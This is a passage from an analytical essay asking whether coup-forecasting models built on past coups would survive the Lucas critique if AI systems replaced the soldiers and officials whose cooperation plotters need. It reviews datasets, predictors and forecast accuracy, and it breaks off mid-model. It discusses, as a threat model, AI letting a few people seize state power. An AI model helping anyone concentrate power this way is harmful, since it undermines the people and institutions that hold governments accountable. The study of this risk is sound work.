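# The Lucas critique and coup forecasting: would models built on past coups still hold if AI changed how states are staffed?

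## What does the Lucas critique say, and why ask it of coup forecasts?

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics about the limits of statistical models built on past behaviour. People's choices depend on their circumstances, so a relation measured under one set of circumstances may not hold under another. Robert Lucas published the argument in 1976 as a criticism of the models that governments then used to plan inflation and employment. Coup forecasters use the record of past coups to estimate how likely a coup is in each country. Their models resemble the ones Lucas criticised because they relate an outcome to the conditions that came before it but leave out the people whose decisions connect the two.

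Suppose a researcher finds that coups have come more often after recessions. For nearly all of the period in the data, a plotter needed many people, including officers to bring their units out, soldiers to obey those officers, and clerks and technicians to keep the ministries running the next morning. A recession plausibly helps a plotter because people who have gone unpaid are easier to recruit and less keen to defend the government. If AI systems came to do much of this work and a plotter needed only a few people, a recession might matter less, since a plotter can find a few committed conspirators in good years too. But it might matter more if hard times are what push those few to act. The old data can't show which is right, because it includes no plotters who could replace most of these people with AI.

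*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) defines a coup attempt as an open and unconstitutional bid to remove the head of state, made by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The online text *coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. If we assume a round 150 countries over 75 years, that is 491 attempts in roughly 11,000 country-years. The base rate, meaning the average frequency of attempts per country per year, is then a little over 4 percent. The count may change, because Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions to their data were coming.

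A forecasting model tries to improve on the base rate by asking which countries and years are riskier than average. The simplest useful one fits on a line:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b·R

Here p is the chance of a coup attempt in a given country and year. R is a predictor, a measured condition that helps to estimate that chance. In this example, R is 1 if the country was in recession the year before and 0 if it was not. The coefficient b determines how much the estimated risk changes with R, and a sets the general level. This form, called a logit model, keeps p between 0 and 1. With the invented values a = −3.2 and b = 0.7, the risk is 3.9 percent in an ordinary year and 7.6 percent after a recession.

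Forecasters often grade such models by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with a coup attempt above a randomly chosen case without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so if a rose by the same amount for every country, the AUROC would stay the same even though every predicted probability would be too low.

A researcher fits a and b to decades in which humans staffed the state. The question is whether those values would still hold if AI changed that staffing.

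### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s economists had large statistical models of whole economies, and many contained a Phillips curve, a relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. Some inferred that a government could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives this inference as the classic example of the fallacy. On Lucas's account, producers raised output when prices rose because they partly mistook a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. If a government made higher inflation permanent, producers would come to expect it, and the extra output would disappear.

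The general version is more useful for other fields. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described the standard model of the time as

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

where y is the state of the economy, x is the set of conditions that come from outside the model (including government policy), and ε stands for random shocks. F is the form of the relation and θ is the list of numbers that the economist estimates from past data. To compare two policies, one estimated θ, fed in two different future paths for x, and looked at which path gave the better y.

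This procedure works only if θ stays the same when x starts to behave differently, and Lucas saw no reason to expect that. θ summarizes decision rules, such as how much of their income households spend and how much firms invest when taxes fall. People settled on those rules based on what they expected x to do. Once they notice that x is behaving differently, the old rules no longer serve them, so they change the rules, and θ changes too.

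Lucas then wrote down what a sound model would need. Policy follows a rule of its own,

x(t) = G( y(t), λ, η(t) )

in which λ is the list of numbers that describes the rule and η is a random disturbance. The rest of the economy follows

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t) )

The only new element is the expression θ(λ). A change in λ now affects the outcome both by altering x, which the standard models allowed for, and by altering θ, which they held fixed. The economist therefore has to estimate how θ depends on λ.

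Whether the new θ can be forecast also depends on how people learn of the change. Lucas thought there was some hope of forecasting it if a government announces a new rule and everybody understands it. If the change comes piecemeal and unannounced, people learn of it gradually and at first see it mostly as noise, so the movement in θ may be impossible to predict. The spread of AI through armies and ministries looks far more like piecemeal change than like an announced rule.

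Marcellino and Salmon (2001), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, boil the argument down to three short equations, which also give a clean way to define the remaining terms:

y(t+1) = γ · (the value of x that people expect next period) + error

x(t+1) = λ · x(t) + error

therefore y(t+1) = λγ · x(t) + error

People react with strength γ to the x they expect, and a share λ of today's x carries over into tomorrow. A researcher who plots their reaction, y, against the previous x finds a slope of λγ. If γ is 2 and λ is 0.3, the slope is 0.6. If λ rises to 0.9, the slope becomes 1.8, though people react to their expectations exactly as before.

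The third equation, taken alone, is a reduced-form model. It records how outcomes move with predictors and does not model the choices in between. The one-line coup model above is reduced-form too, and its b sits where λγ sits here. A structural model starts from actors' aims, options and constraints and derives the outcomes from them. In this toy case the structural modeller would estimate λ from the history of x, divide it out, and keep γ. A quantity like γ is a deep parameter, one that the modeller assumes will stay the same when policy or circumstances change. A regime, in this vocabulary, is a period or setting in which a model's parameters are constant. (It has nothing to do with forms of government, for which the term here is "political regime".)

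Parameters that economists call deep may still change when policy does. Heckman (1999) judged in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters, and Rust warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that truly policy-invariant ones may not exist.

### The older idea of autonomy

Lucas did not claim to have discovered the problem. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces it to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who complained in 1938 that Jan Tinbergen's business-cycle models contained no "autonomous" relations. A relation is autonomous to the degree that it survives when other relations in the system change. Trygve Haavelmo illustrated this in 1944 with a car driven on a flat, dry road, where a driver can measure very precisely how top speed depends on the pressure on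 the pedal. That measurement is good enough for driving, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Jacob Marschak added in 1953 that the structure of an economy can change through government decisions or through things no government controls, such as a sudden shift in people's attitudes. Leonid Hurwicz later defined "structural" relative to a stated set of changes, so a relation may be structural for one kind of change and not another. Asking whether a coefficient in a coup model is stable therefore requires naming the change it has to withstand.

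### A worked example: spending out of income

Lucas's first example was household spending, and a simplified version shows how large the effect can be. A household gets an unexpected extra dollar of income this year. A share ρ of that increase remains next year, ρ² the year after, and so on. The household can save and borrow freely at an interest rate r, and it prefers steady spending. How much of the dollar does it spend this year?

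It first works out what the whole run of extra income is worth today, discounting later years by the interest rate:

1 + ρ/(1+r) + ρ²/(1+r)² + … = (1+r) / (1+r−ρ)

Then it spreads that sum evenly over all the years to come. With no end date, this means spending a share r/(1+r) of it each year, a rule that QuantEcon's *The Permanent Income Model* derives in full. Multiply the two expressions and the response of spending to the surprise dollar is

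r / (1 + r − ρ)

which is also what Jappelli and Pistaferri (2010), in *The Consumption Response to Income Changes*, obtain. With r at 0.05 it takes these values:

| Share of the income surprise that lasts into the next year (ρ) | Spending this year out of one surprise dollar |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

An economist with data from a time when ρ was 0.5 relates spending to income surprises and finds a coefficient of 0.09. More years of such data only make the estimate tighter. Then work changes so that raises last longer, and ρ rises to 0.95. The old model predicts that an unexpected $100 will lead to about $9 of extra spending, but households that understand the change spend $50. Tastes and the interest rate have not changed, and the economist made no measurement error. The coefficient was never fixed, and Econ-ARK's *Consumption Functions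 and the Permanent Income Hypothesis* says it has no "true" value. A good fit does not protect a model from this failure, as Campbell and Mankiw (1989) note in *Consumption, Income, and Interest Rates* when they recall Lucas's argument.

The formula makes idealized assumptions, including that households can borrow freely and plan over an infinite horizon. Jappelli and Pistaferri report simulations by Kaplan and Violante in which more realistic households spend 0.05 of a temporary income shock and 0.77 of a permanent one. If those households cannot borrow, the shares rise to 0.18 and 0.93. The gap is then smaller than in the table, but the coefficient is still about five times as large when households expect the shock to be permanent.

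Lucas got a similar order of magnitude for business investment. If a tax credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, by his arithmetic switching it on would move firms' desired capital about 4.5 times as much as a standard model implied. The standard model treated every credit as permanent, but firms would hurry to use one they expected to lose.

The coup model's recession coefficient could change for the same reason even without AI. An officer who expects the army's pay to recover next year has less reason to risk execution than one who expects it to stay low for a decade. A coefficient estimated during an era of short recessions might therefore understate the coup risk from a long one.

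### What Lucas granted

The Lucas critique is mainly about using economic models to compare policies over the long run. Lucas praised the same models' forecasting record and expected it to improve. He wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting.

He had an explanation for the good record. Working forecasters did not really treat θ as fixed. They refitted their equations often, largely ignored data from before 1947, and when an equation had been missing in one direction for several quarters they shifted its intercept to compensate. Lucas compared this to a method of Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which θ takes a small random step each period:

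θ(t+1) = θ(t) + a random step

Under that description, the recent past is a good guide to the next few quarters. Over a long horizon, the steps add up without limit, and the model is compatible with almost any outcome. The short-run exceptions are changes that people understand at once. Lucas's example was an openly temporary income-tax surcharge, since households would immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

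Applied to coups, this concession protects much of current practice. The critique poses little threat to a forecast for next year if armies and ministries run much as they did last year, but it could undermine a forecast for a decade in which AI has taken over a large part of their work. The concession also offers less reassurance here than in economics, because the forecasters Lucas discussed got new data every quarter and could see when their models were going wrong. Coup attempts have averaged six or seven a year worldwide, so a coefficient could drift for a long time before anyone noticed.

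Lucas also did not prove that the shifts are always large. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, argue that the critique is a hypothesis to be tested for each model. A reduced-form model may hold up because the policy change was modest, or because people kept forming their expectations as before. Economists have run such tests on monetary policy, with mixed results.

The argument requires only that colonels would act differently if their situation were different. It does not require them to be perfectly rational, though readers often suppose it does. Lucas favoured "rational expectations", the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities, but Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that this was one possible solution to the problem he raised, and that the problem remains without it.

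### A technology in the place of a policy

Lucas wrote about changes in government policy, but his argument can also apply to a technology such as AI. In his definition, λ governs policy "and other 'shocks'", and Estrella and Fuhrer likewise note that the critique covers shifts in the behaviour of any of the agents in a model. The argument doesn't depend on who causes the change, because θ summarises choices, which depend on what people can do and what they expect, and a technology can alter both. In the coup model, λ would be something like the share of the work of ministries and barracks that AI systems do, and the question is whether a and b depend on it.

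In a footnote, Lucas mentioned technology as a source of parameter drift separate from the one he cared about. New techniques change what firms can produce, which moves θ directly, whatever anybody expects. AI's direct effect on a coup, where a plotter needs fewer people because machines do the work, is therefore closer to Haavelmo's car with a new engine than to the income example. Lucas's own mechanism applies to the people who still have to choose. An officer deciding whether to join a plot has to guess how many others will join and whether the government will find out. If AI changes the odds of either, the officer's choice changes, even in a unit that has never used the technology.

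The direct route also makes the critique somewhat harder to dismiss for AI than for monetary policy. Marcellino and Salmon object that truly rational people would have foreseen that policy might change and chosen rules that allowed for it, so they would not need to revise their behaviour when it did. This objection has some force for interest rates, which move within a range that everyone has seen before. It is much less convincing for officers in 1975, who can hardly have allowed for software that does a garrison's paperwork or reads its messages.

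The same two economists argue that the critique does not arise when a new policy instrument is missing from the model, because nobody can simulate a variable that is not in the equations. That is reasonable for an economist comparing policies. A coup forecaster, however, keeps publishing a probability for every country each year from a model with no term for AI, and each probability tacitly assumes that λ has not changed.

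## What do coup forecasting models use as predictors, and how well do they forecast?

Early coup models were built to explain past coups. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jackman related the coup records of 30 African states between 1960 and 1975 to four predictors: social mobilization (roughly, how far literacy and work outside farming had spread), the size of the largest ethnic group, the size of the winning party and electoral turnout. Because it had only one observation per country, the model could identify which states were prone to coups but not the years when a coup was most likely. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) catalogued 42 studies that together proposed about a hundred causes of coups, but researchers had not agreed on a standard model.

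### From a list of coups to a forecast

Forecasters start with a list of past coup events. Most use Powell and Thyne's, which merged 14 earlier lists. *Political Fragility* (2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, uses a version that runs to September 2023 and contains 491 attempts in 97 countries, including 23 in Bolivia and 20 in Argentina. A different list would change which events the model has to explain. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, partly because it includes attempts by people outside the state and 281 conspiracies.

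The next step is to build a table with a row for each country and year. One column records whether there was a coup attempt, and the others hold the predictors, usually from the year before. The lag matters because a coup can damage the economy. Cebotari and colleagues found that growth was more than one percentage point lower in the year before a coup than in calm periods, and lower still in the year of the coup. Annual data can't show how much of that further drop came after the coup.

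Even lagged predictors can contain information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. Ghana's army overthrew the government in 1966, the country held elections in 1969, and another coup followed in 1972. In such data, the number of years until the next election would look like a useful predictor, partly because some of those elections happened only as a result of coups. A forecaster working in real time would not know about them. Partly for this reason, Andreas Beger and Michael Ward left election timing out of their 2017 model (*Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*, Predictive Heuristics). They also lost about 30 percent of their country-years, and about 30 percent of the coup attempts, to missing data. Many of the gaps were in newly independent states in the 1960s and 1970s, where coups were especially likely.

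Forecasters then fit a model to the data. Some use the logit model described earlier, but many recent forecasters use a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the country-years by yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below some level and then whether there was a coup in the past ten years, until each branch holds fairly similar cases. Its forecast for a new case depends on how often coups occurred among the past cases on the same branch. Each tree is built from a random resample of the data, with a random selection of predictors available at each split, and the forest averages their forecasts.

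A random forest is also a reduced-form model, although it has no single coefficient b. In Lucas's notation, its θ is all of its splits and the coup frequencies at the ends of the branches. These can go out of date just as b can. Because the forest only averages past cases, it also cannot produce a pattern that none of them showed.

Finally, the forecaster tests the model on years left out of its training data. Cebotari and colleagues trained on 1970–2009 and scored the forecasts for 2010–11, then trained on 1970–2011 and scored 2012–13, and so on up to 2019. They used those scores to choose between a random forest and another method, and kept 2020–22 for the final test.

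### Which predictors hold up

Gassebner and colleagues tested which proposed causes of coups still predict them when the other variables in the model change. They used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011 and 66 candidate predictors. Seven went into every regression because earlier studies had used them most: income per person, economic growth, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. To these they added every possible combination of up to three of the other 59, which took about 34,000 regressions. They repeated this for each of the 59 in turn, and then again with a separate intercept for every country, for a total of over three million regressions. They counted a predictor as robust if more than 90 percent of the distribution of its estimated coefficients lay on one side of zero.

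In the basic set, slow economic growth, a previous coup and the time since the last coup passed the test. Only eight of the other 59 variables did: government crises, purges, general strikes, state repression, political instability, insecure property rights, a shortage of democracies in the region and, to the researchers' surprise, slow population growth. When each country has its own intercept, general strikes no longer pass, but civil war, riots, a small population and the age of the political regime do. On the average estimate, economic growth five percentage points lower raises a country's coup risk by about 0.07 percentage points in a given month, or nearly one point over a year.

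Income per person, democracy and the traits of the armed forces all failed as predictors, although more studies had used income than any other predictor. The number of rival military organisations is a common measure of coup-proofing (steps a leader takes to make a coup harder), and its estimates in the main version of the analysis were almost exactly half positive and half negative. This doesn't prove that coup-proofing is useless, because leaders may divide their armies when they already fear a coup, which would hide any benefit. The researchers also warn against treating a failed predictor as irrelevant.

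This test is weaker evidence that old coefficients will last than its size suggests, because it varies which other predictors are in the model but not the period. The regressions include a separate intercept, a, for each decade, but each regression fits a single coefficient for growth, b, to all sixty years.

Cebotari and colleagues measured how much each predictor moves the forecast, using data on 192 countries and 55 predictors. For each country and year, they divided the difference between the model's forecast and the average forecast among the predictors. They did this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much the forecast changes when a predictor is added to each possible set of the others. Over 1970–2019, the most important predictor was the share of elderly people in the population, with young populations at higher risk. A recent coup came next, followed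 by low income, weak growth, political instability, conflict and a lack of democracy. Political instability has become more important since 2000.

Most of these predictors matter only over part of their range:

| Predictor | Where the estimated coup risk changes |
|---|---|
| People aged 65 and over | Higher when they are less than about 5 percent of the population |
| Time since the last coup | Drops clearly only after about 23 years |
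| Number of past coups | Lower with none, much higher with three or more |
| Income per person | Higher below about 2,500 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power (PPP) |
| Economic growth | Higher below 2–4 percent; no further benefit above 5–6 percent |
| Food inflation | Higher above 10–15 percent |

The predictors also interact. Even in past data, weak growth raises the estimated risk of a coup much more in poor countries than in rich ones. A random forest can learn such interactions if the data contain enough examples of each setting.

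Income can matter in the IMF model and still fail the earlier test, because a forest model can use a threshold near $2,500 that a linear model smooths over, and a predictor can improve forecasts even if its coefficient changes sign depending on what else is in the equation. But studies also disagree about economic predictors more broadly. In LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, four master's students report on models of 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, in which growth, inflation and poverty were relatively weak predictors on their own.

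Cebotari and colleagues warn that none of their results establishes a causal relationship. An old population, for example, may simply be a good marker of a rich and settled country, rather than something that prevents coups. But they also conclude that better policies in fragile states are likely to be especially effective at preventing political breakdown. That is a claim about what would happen if somebody changed the predictors, and Lucas objected to using reduced-form models to make such claims.

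### How accurate the forecasts are

In the final test on 2020–22, the IMF model's AUROC was 0.878, so it ranked a coup case above a case without one about 88 times in 100. Ten countries had coups in the test period, and all but Myanmar were among the 25 the model ranked as most at risk.

This is a good result, but the other 16 countries in that top 25 had no coup. Cebotari and colleagues add that the model mostly picks up lasting differences between countries and responds less to passing shocks, so it predicts where a coup will happen better than when. The test years also immediately followed the training years, and people staffed armies and ministries in both periods. Lucas expected models to do well when conditions stay the same, so the score can't show whether the model would still forecast well after a change in who does the state's work.

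Other forecasters had been publishing machine-learning forecasts of coups for years before the IMF team, which believed it was the first to apply machine learning to coups. Jay Ulfelder issued yearly coup forecasts for 2012 to 2015. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) forecast irregular leadership changes, a broader category that includes successful mass uprisings, for April to September 2014. They had only 45 cases to learn from, spread over 13 years and up to 168 countries.

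For 2017, Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, published coup probabilities for 161 countries. Their predictors included the leader's time in office and route to power, the type of political regime, income, growth, infant mortality, food and oil prices, past coups, and the spread of mobile phones and the internet. They fitted separate models for successful and failed attempts, using a random forest and a lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors) for each, and combined the averages with the usual rule for "either or both":

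P(attempt) = 1 − (1 − P(success)) · (1 − P(failure))

In the forecast, Turkey, where a coup had failed the summer before, had a 4 percent chance of a successful coup and a 6 percent chance of a failed one, or about 10 percent for any attempt. Burundi ranked highest at 12 percent. Summed over all countries, the probabilities implied about five attempts, which the two forecasters thought was probably too many because coups had become rarer.

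The United States had an estimated risk of about 2 percent, ranking 103rd of the 161 countries. This was higher than almost every other rich democracy because some of the models used infant mortality, which is comparatively high there. Beger and Ward noted that observers were worried about possible breaks with American democratic tradition, and that their models could not easily account for these "by definition". The LSE students' models later had the same limitation and entirely missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The large-scale use of AI in armies and ministries would pose the same problem, because it has no counterpart in the data.

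The method behind the 2017 forecast had an AUROC of 0.806 on the years 2007 to 2016. For their 2020 forecasts, Beger and Ward used random forests alone and reported 0.810 on the years 2010 to 2019, according to Predictive Heuristics. When events are rare, AUROC can be high even if most warnings are false. Only 18 country-years in the later test, about 1.2 percent of the total, had a coup attempt. Precision, the share of flagged cases in which an attempt happened, was 0.047 when averaged over the possible cut-offs. That is about four times better than flagging countries at random, but it still means that about 19 in 20 warnings were false.

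The small number of events also makes the forecasts hard to test. With 18 cases, two or three unexpected coups in stable countries would noticeably lower the score, and a real change in the coefficients could be hard to tell from bad luck.

CoupCast, which the nonprofit One Earth Future managed from 2016 to 2021, made monthly forecasts. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, a summary of a Washington Post report, the team first trained regression models on 1950–74 to predict 1975, then added those predictions to the data and retrained the models to predict 1976, and so on to the present. Combining these models with a random forest worked much better than using either alone. In 2021 the system predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali. CoupCast was retrained every year, a practice Lucas credited for economists' good short-term record, but it had far less data than economists did, with only about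 600 coup cases from seven decades.

*Predicting Regime Change* also reports that One Earth Future's director came to doubt that the forecasts could affect policy much, which was one reason for handing the project to the University of Central Florida. The published estimates stop in August 2021. Jonathan Powell, co-author of the coup list, now directs the project, which announced on its page, CoupCast, that it would relaunch in spring 2025.

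### Forecasts from 2025 onwards

Less has been published about the accuracy of newer forecasts. In *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, Djuve presents monthly models of how political regimes end, based on more than 230 years of data and over 2,000 regime changes. The models forecast three years ahead and treat coups and self-coups separately. In a self-coup, a sitting leader seizes powers that the constitution withholds. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes self-coups because nobody unseats the head of state. In the abstract, Djuve calls the models high-performing but gives no scores there. Denmark's export credit agency, EIFO, includes coup attempts among the events in its 2025 model of risky political regimes. The LSE students give no AUROC for their model.

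People also forecast coups by judgment, without a fitted model. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked for judgments on *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* over a six-month window, and the answer was yes, because an elite army unit seized power in Madagascar in 2025. That result was unsurprising given the recent rate of coup attempts. Sub-Saharan Africa had 14 between January 2020 and September 2023. If half of them succeeded, as in the long-run record, the chance of at least one success in any six months was about 60 percent.

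### What the predictors leave out

Coup forecasting models use predictors such as growth, income, age structure, past coups and food prices. These describe the country in which a plot takes place, but hardly any predictor measures whose cooperation the plotters need or how many people must cooperate.

The exceptions are mostly about the army. The IMF model includes military spending and the size of the armed forces. In the LSE students' models, the armed forces' influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. Influence is closer to a measure of what a plotter can do, but an army with great influence over ministers might still need hundreds of officers to agree before it could remove them. Beger and Ward left out military variables because the data had too many gaps. They also repeated Ulfelder's point that some of what a forecaster would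 most want to know about an army, such as infighting, is hard to measure.

Some political scientists use the size of the "winning coalition", the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power, as a predictor. Two of the 42 studies that Gassebner and colleagues catalogued included it, but it was not among the 66 predictors they tested. *Coups* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, lists coalition size as one of three structural conditions for a likely coup and argues that the risk is highest when the coalition is small or medium-sized. Even this measure covers the people who keep a leader in office, who may not be the people a plotter must recruit to remove that leader.

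Forecasters can add a technology to a model once they have historical data on it. Beger and Ward included phones and the internet because coup plotters must convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, and seizing the television station no longer guarantees that. They could include them because phones and the internet had spread at different speeds through countries with and without coups. No comparable data exist for AI that does the work of soldiers and officials.

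If AI systems replaced soldiers, the existing predictors could even shift risk estimates in the wrong direction. In the IMF model, estimated coup risk rises with the share of the labour force that serves in the armed forces. Suppose a government replaced half its soldiers with AI systems that a handful of officers controlled. That share would fall and, other things equal, the estimated risk would tend to fall too, although a plotter might now need to win over only those officers.

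## Whose choices lie behind the coefficients?

A coefficient on growth or income summarises how officers, officials, citizens and leaders respond to those conditions. Whether it will last depends on who is responding and why. Gassebner and colleagues sort the many theories of coups by a calculation that a plotter might make before acting:

expected payoff = S · B + (1 − S) · C

Here S is the chance that the coup succeeds, B is what the plotters gain if it does, and C is the payoff if it fails, a negative number for exile, torture or execution. A rational plotter acts when the expected payoff from a coup is higher than the payoff from leaving things as they are. Most of the theories link their predictor to coups through S, which depends largely on what people outside the plot will do.

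### Growth and income

Researchers have offered at least three explanations for why coups should follow recessions, each concerning different people. Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, assume that citizens cannot see a ruler's policy choices but can see how the economy is doing. A recession lowers their opinion of the ruler and makes them more willing to obey a new one, so plotters can expect less resistance. In their data, a recession in the previous year raises the probability of a coup attempt by 47 percent on average. On this account, the growth coefficient measures expected obedience, which would include officials' willingness to keep working for whoever takes over.

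Casper, whose work Gassebner and colleagues review, looks instead at the elite whose loyalty a government buys. He argues that countries under an IMF programme face a higher coup risk because the programme's conditions limit what the government can hand out to this elite. A recession could have the same effect on a government with no such programme. In the third account, Dorsch and Maarek's *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies* (2015), the elite fears the citizens. Citizens draw conclusions about the leader from a bad economic shock, and the elite removes the leader to reset those beliefs before a revolution starts.

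All three accounts can explain why coups are more common after a recession, so a negative growth coefficient doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ once circumstances change. A government that needed fewer soldiers could more easily keep paying them through a recession. If recessions lead to coups because governments struggle to pay for loyalty, this would weaken the link between growth and coups. But it wouldn't reduce the threat from the crowds that elites fear in Dorsch and Maarek's account.

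Researchers also disagree about whether growth matters at all. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, found no clear relation between growth and coup attempts in 151 states from the early 1960s to 2008. Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, used data from 1979 onwards and found a clear relation in all but one of the models that included growth.

Income per person may be a proxy for a leader's ability to pay soldiers. When Powell leaves military spending out of the model, the estimated yearly risk of a coup attempt is 2.2 percent in a fairly rich country (the 80th percentile) and 3.5 percent in a fairly poor one (the 20th). When he adds military spending per soldier, income no longer has a statistically clear effect. He concludes that earlier studies had attributed the effect of military funding to income, and that wealth matters only because it lets a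 government pay for coup-proofing.

His tables support this less strongly than his wording suggests. The income coefficient shrinks from −0.075 to −0.043 when he adds spending, so more than half of it remains, and the standard errors (0.032 and 0.042) are large enough that it may hardly have changed. The two models also cover somewhat different sets of country-years. But if he is even partly right, the income coefficient depends on a budget decision. Leaders who spent the same revenue on machines instead of soldiers' pay could break the link between income and coups.

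### What officers expect of one another

Past coups are among the strongest predictors of new ones. Powell estimates that a country with a coup attempt last year has a 38 percent risk of another this year. After five years without an attempt the risk is 17 percent, and after ten it is about 5 percent.

A common explanation is that an earlier coup shows officers that a coup can work. This matters partly because coups tend to succeed when the plotters can make their success look inevitable, as Singh found in *Seizing Power*, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a list of 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-enabled coups, argues on a podcast (AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) that officers do not want to fight each other, and that if there is a struggle they want to be on the winning side. Before a coup, even officers who hate the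 government obey it, because each expects the others to obey and to arrest anyone who doesn't.

The plotters try to replace that expectation with a new one. They may seize the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. Or they may call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed to a coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it. A minority can win this way. In Davidson's example, a plotter has a tenth of the army, and most of the rest prefer the government but do not know that the others do too. Where a coup has recently worked, officers have more reason to believe the next announcement.

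Leaders learn from past coups as well. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that dictators often concentrate power quickly after a failed coup, partly because the attempt reveals who is disloyal. Muammar Gaddafi at first governed Libya with a council of twelve officers. After some of them organised a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977 and put members of his own tribe in sensitive army posts. He added several overlapping paramilitary forces in the 1980s, after another attempt, and held power until 2011.

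The coefficient on past coups therefore combines officers' greater confidence with leaders' greater precautions, and it would change if either did. Some of it may not reflect learning. When Gassebner and colleagues give each country its own intercept, having ever had a coup no longer passes their test. They attribute this to how rarely the variable changes within a country, but the result would also fit if past coups partly mark countries with lasting problems that the model doesn't measure.

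### Political regime type and military spending

Leaders partly choose their country's political regime type, so it is not a fixed background condition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat to them and become more autocratic when insiders are. If so, a democracy coefficient partly reflects which threat leaders feared more.

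Researchers also disagree about how political regimes affect coup risk. Some expect fewer coups in democracies because people regard the government as legitimate, so a usurper would struggle to win their cooperation. Others reply that autocrats can spend more on preventing coups. Powell's estimates are consistent with both views, since they put the yearly risk at 5.8 percent midway between autocracy and democracy but only 1.1 percent at either extreme. In the models of Choulis and colleagues, the odds of an attempt in a democracy are about half those in an autocracy, while Gassebner and colleagues found no robust effect of democracy. A single coefficient for democracy averages over the rise and fall in risk that Powell found, which may be one reason why results differ.

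Military spending is the predictor closest to officers' grievances. Powell would have preferred to measure the grievances themselves, but pay cuts and forced resignations rarely make international news, so he used spending per soldier. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of spending lowers the estimated risk from 3.3 to 1.9 percent. Spending figures combine wages with equipment, as Choulis and colleagues point out, so they can't show which of the two officers are responding to. Spending also reflects leaders' fears. A leader who expects trouble may raise the army's pay, so high spending can accompany high risk even if the money reduces it.

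### Coup-proofing as a cause of the coefficients

Leaders can also change how many people a plotter needs. Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in Zaire in 1965 and ruled for more than thirty years, at first tried to build a professional army. The high command soon forced him to dismiss the prime minister he had appointed, Colonel Leonard Mulamba, and Mobutu began to fear his officers. He created rival forces, among them a presidential division and a civil guard, and made ethnicity a main ground for promotion. He also raised spending per soldier from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975. According to Powell, a plotter in Zaire now needed the cooperation of several units whose purpose was to prevent coups.

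Setting rival forces against the army in this way, known as counterbalancing, seems to make coups fail without making attempts rarer. Powell finds that moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile on one measure of counterbalancing lowers an attempt's chance of success from 69 to 36 percent, but has no clear effect on the number of attempts. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018) reaches the same conclusion with new data on security forces, and also finds that creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. She studied sixteen attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she argues that members of rival forces resist because they expect the new rulers to demote them, and that difficulty in coordinating between forces mattered much less.

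In data from the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers plot it. A model that pools all coups estimates a coefficient for a mixture of the two groups, and that mixture may change.

Researchers disagree about when leaders take these steps. Powell (2017) describes a growing literature on how vulnerable leaders build up rival forces that distrust each other. Sudduth (2017), in *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, argues instead that leaders hold back when the danger is greatest, because coup-proofing offends officers and may itself provoke a coup. She estimated coup risk from several indicators of the military's willingness and ability to act, and found that coup-proofing declines as that risk rises.

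This dispute affects how to interpret the coefficient on counterbalancing. Suppose rival forces have no effect on coups. They will still appear to raise the risk of a coup if vulnerable leaders create most of them, and to lower it if, as Sudduth's results suggest, secure leaders do. The coefficient therefore depends on the rule leaders use to decide when to divide the army. If leaders adopted a different rule, the coefficient would change even if every officer behaved as before. This is Lucas's problem, with the leader's rule in place of λ.

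### A model with n cooperators

A small model can separate how willing people are from how many of them a plotter needs. In this model p, a and b have new meanings. A plotter needs n people, the required cooperators, and each agrees with probability p, independently of the others. A single refusal ends the plot, so the chance of success is

S = p^n

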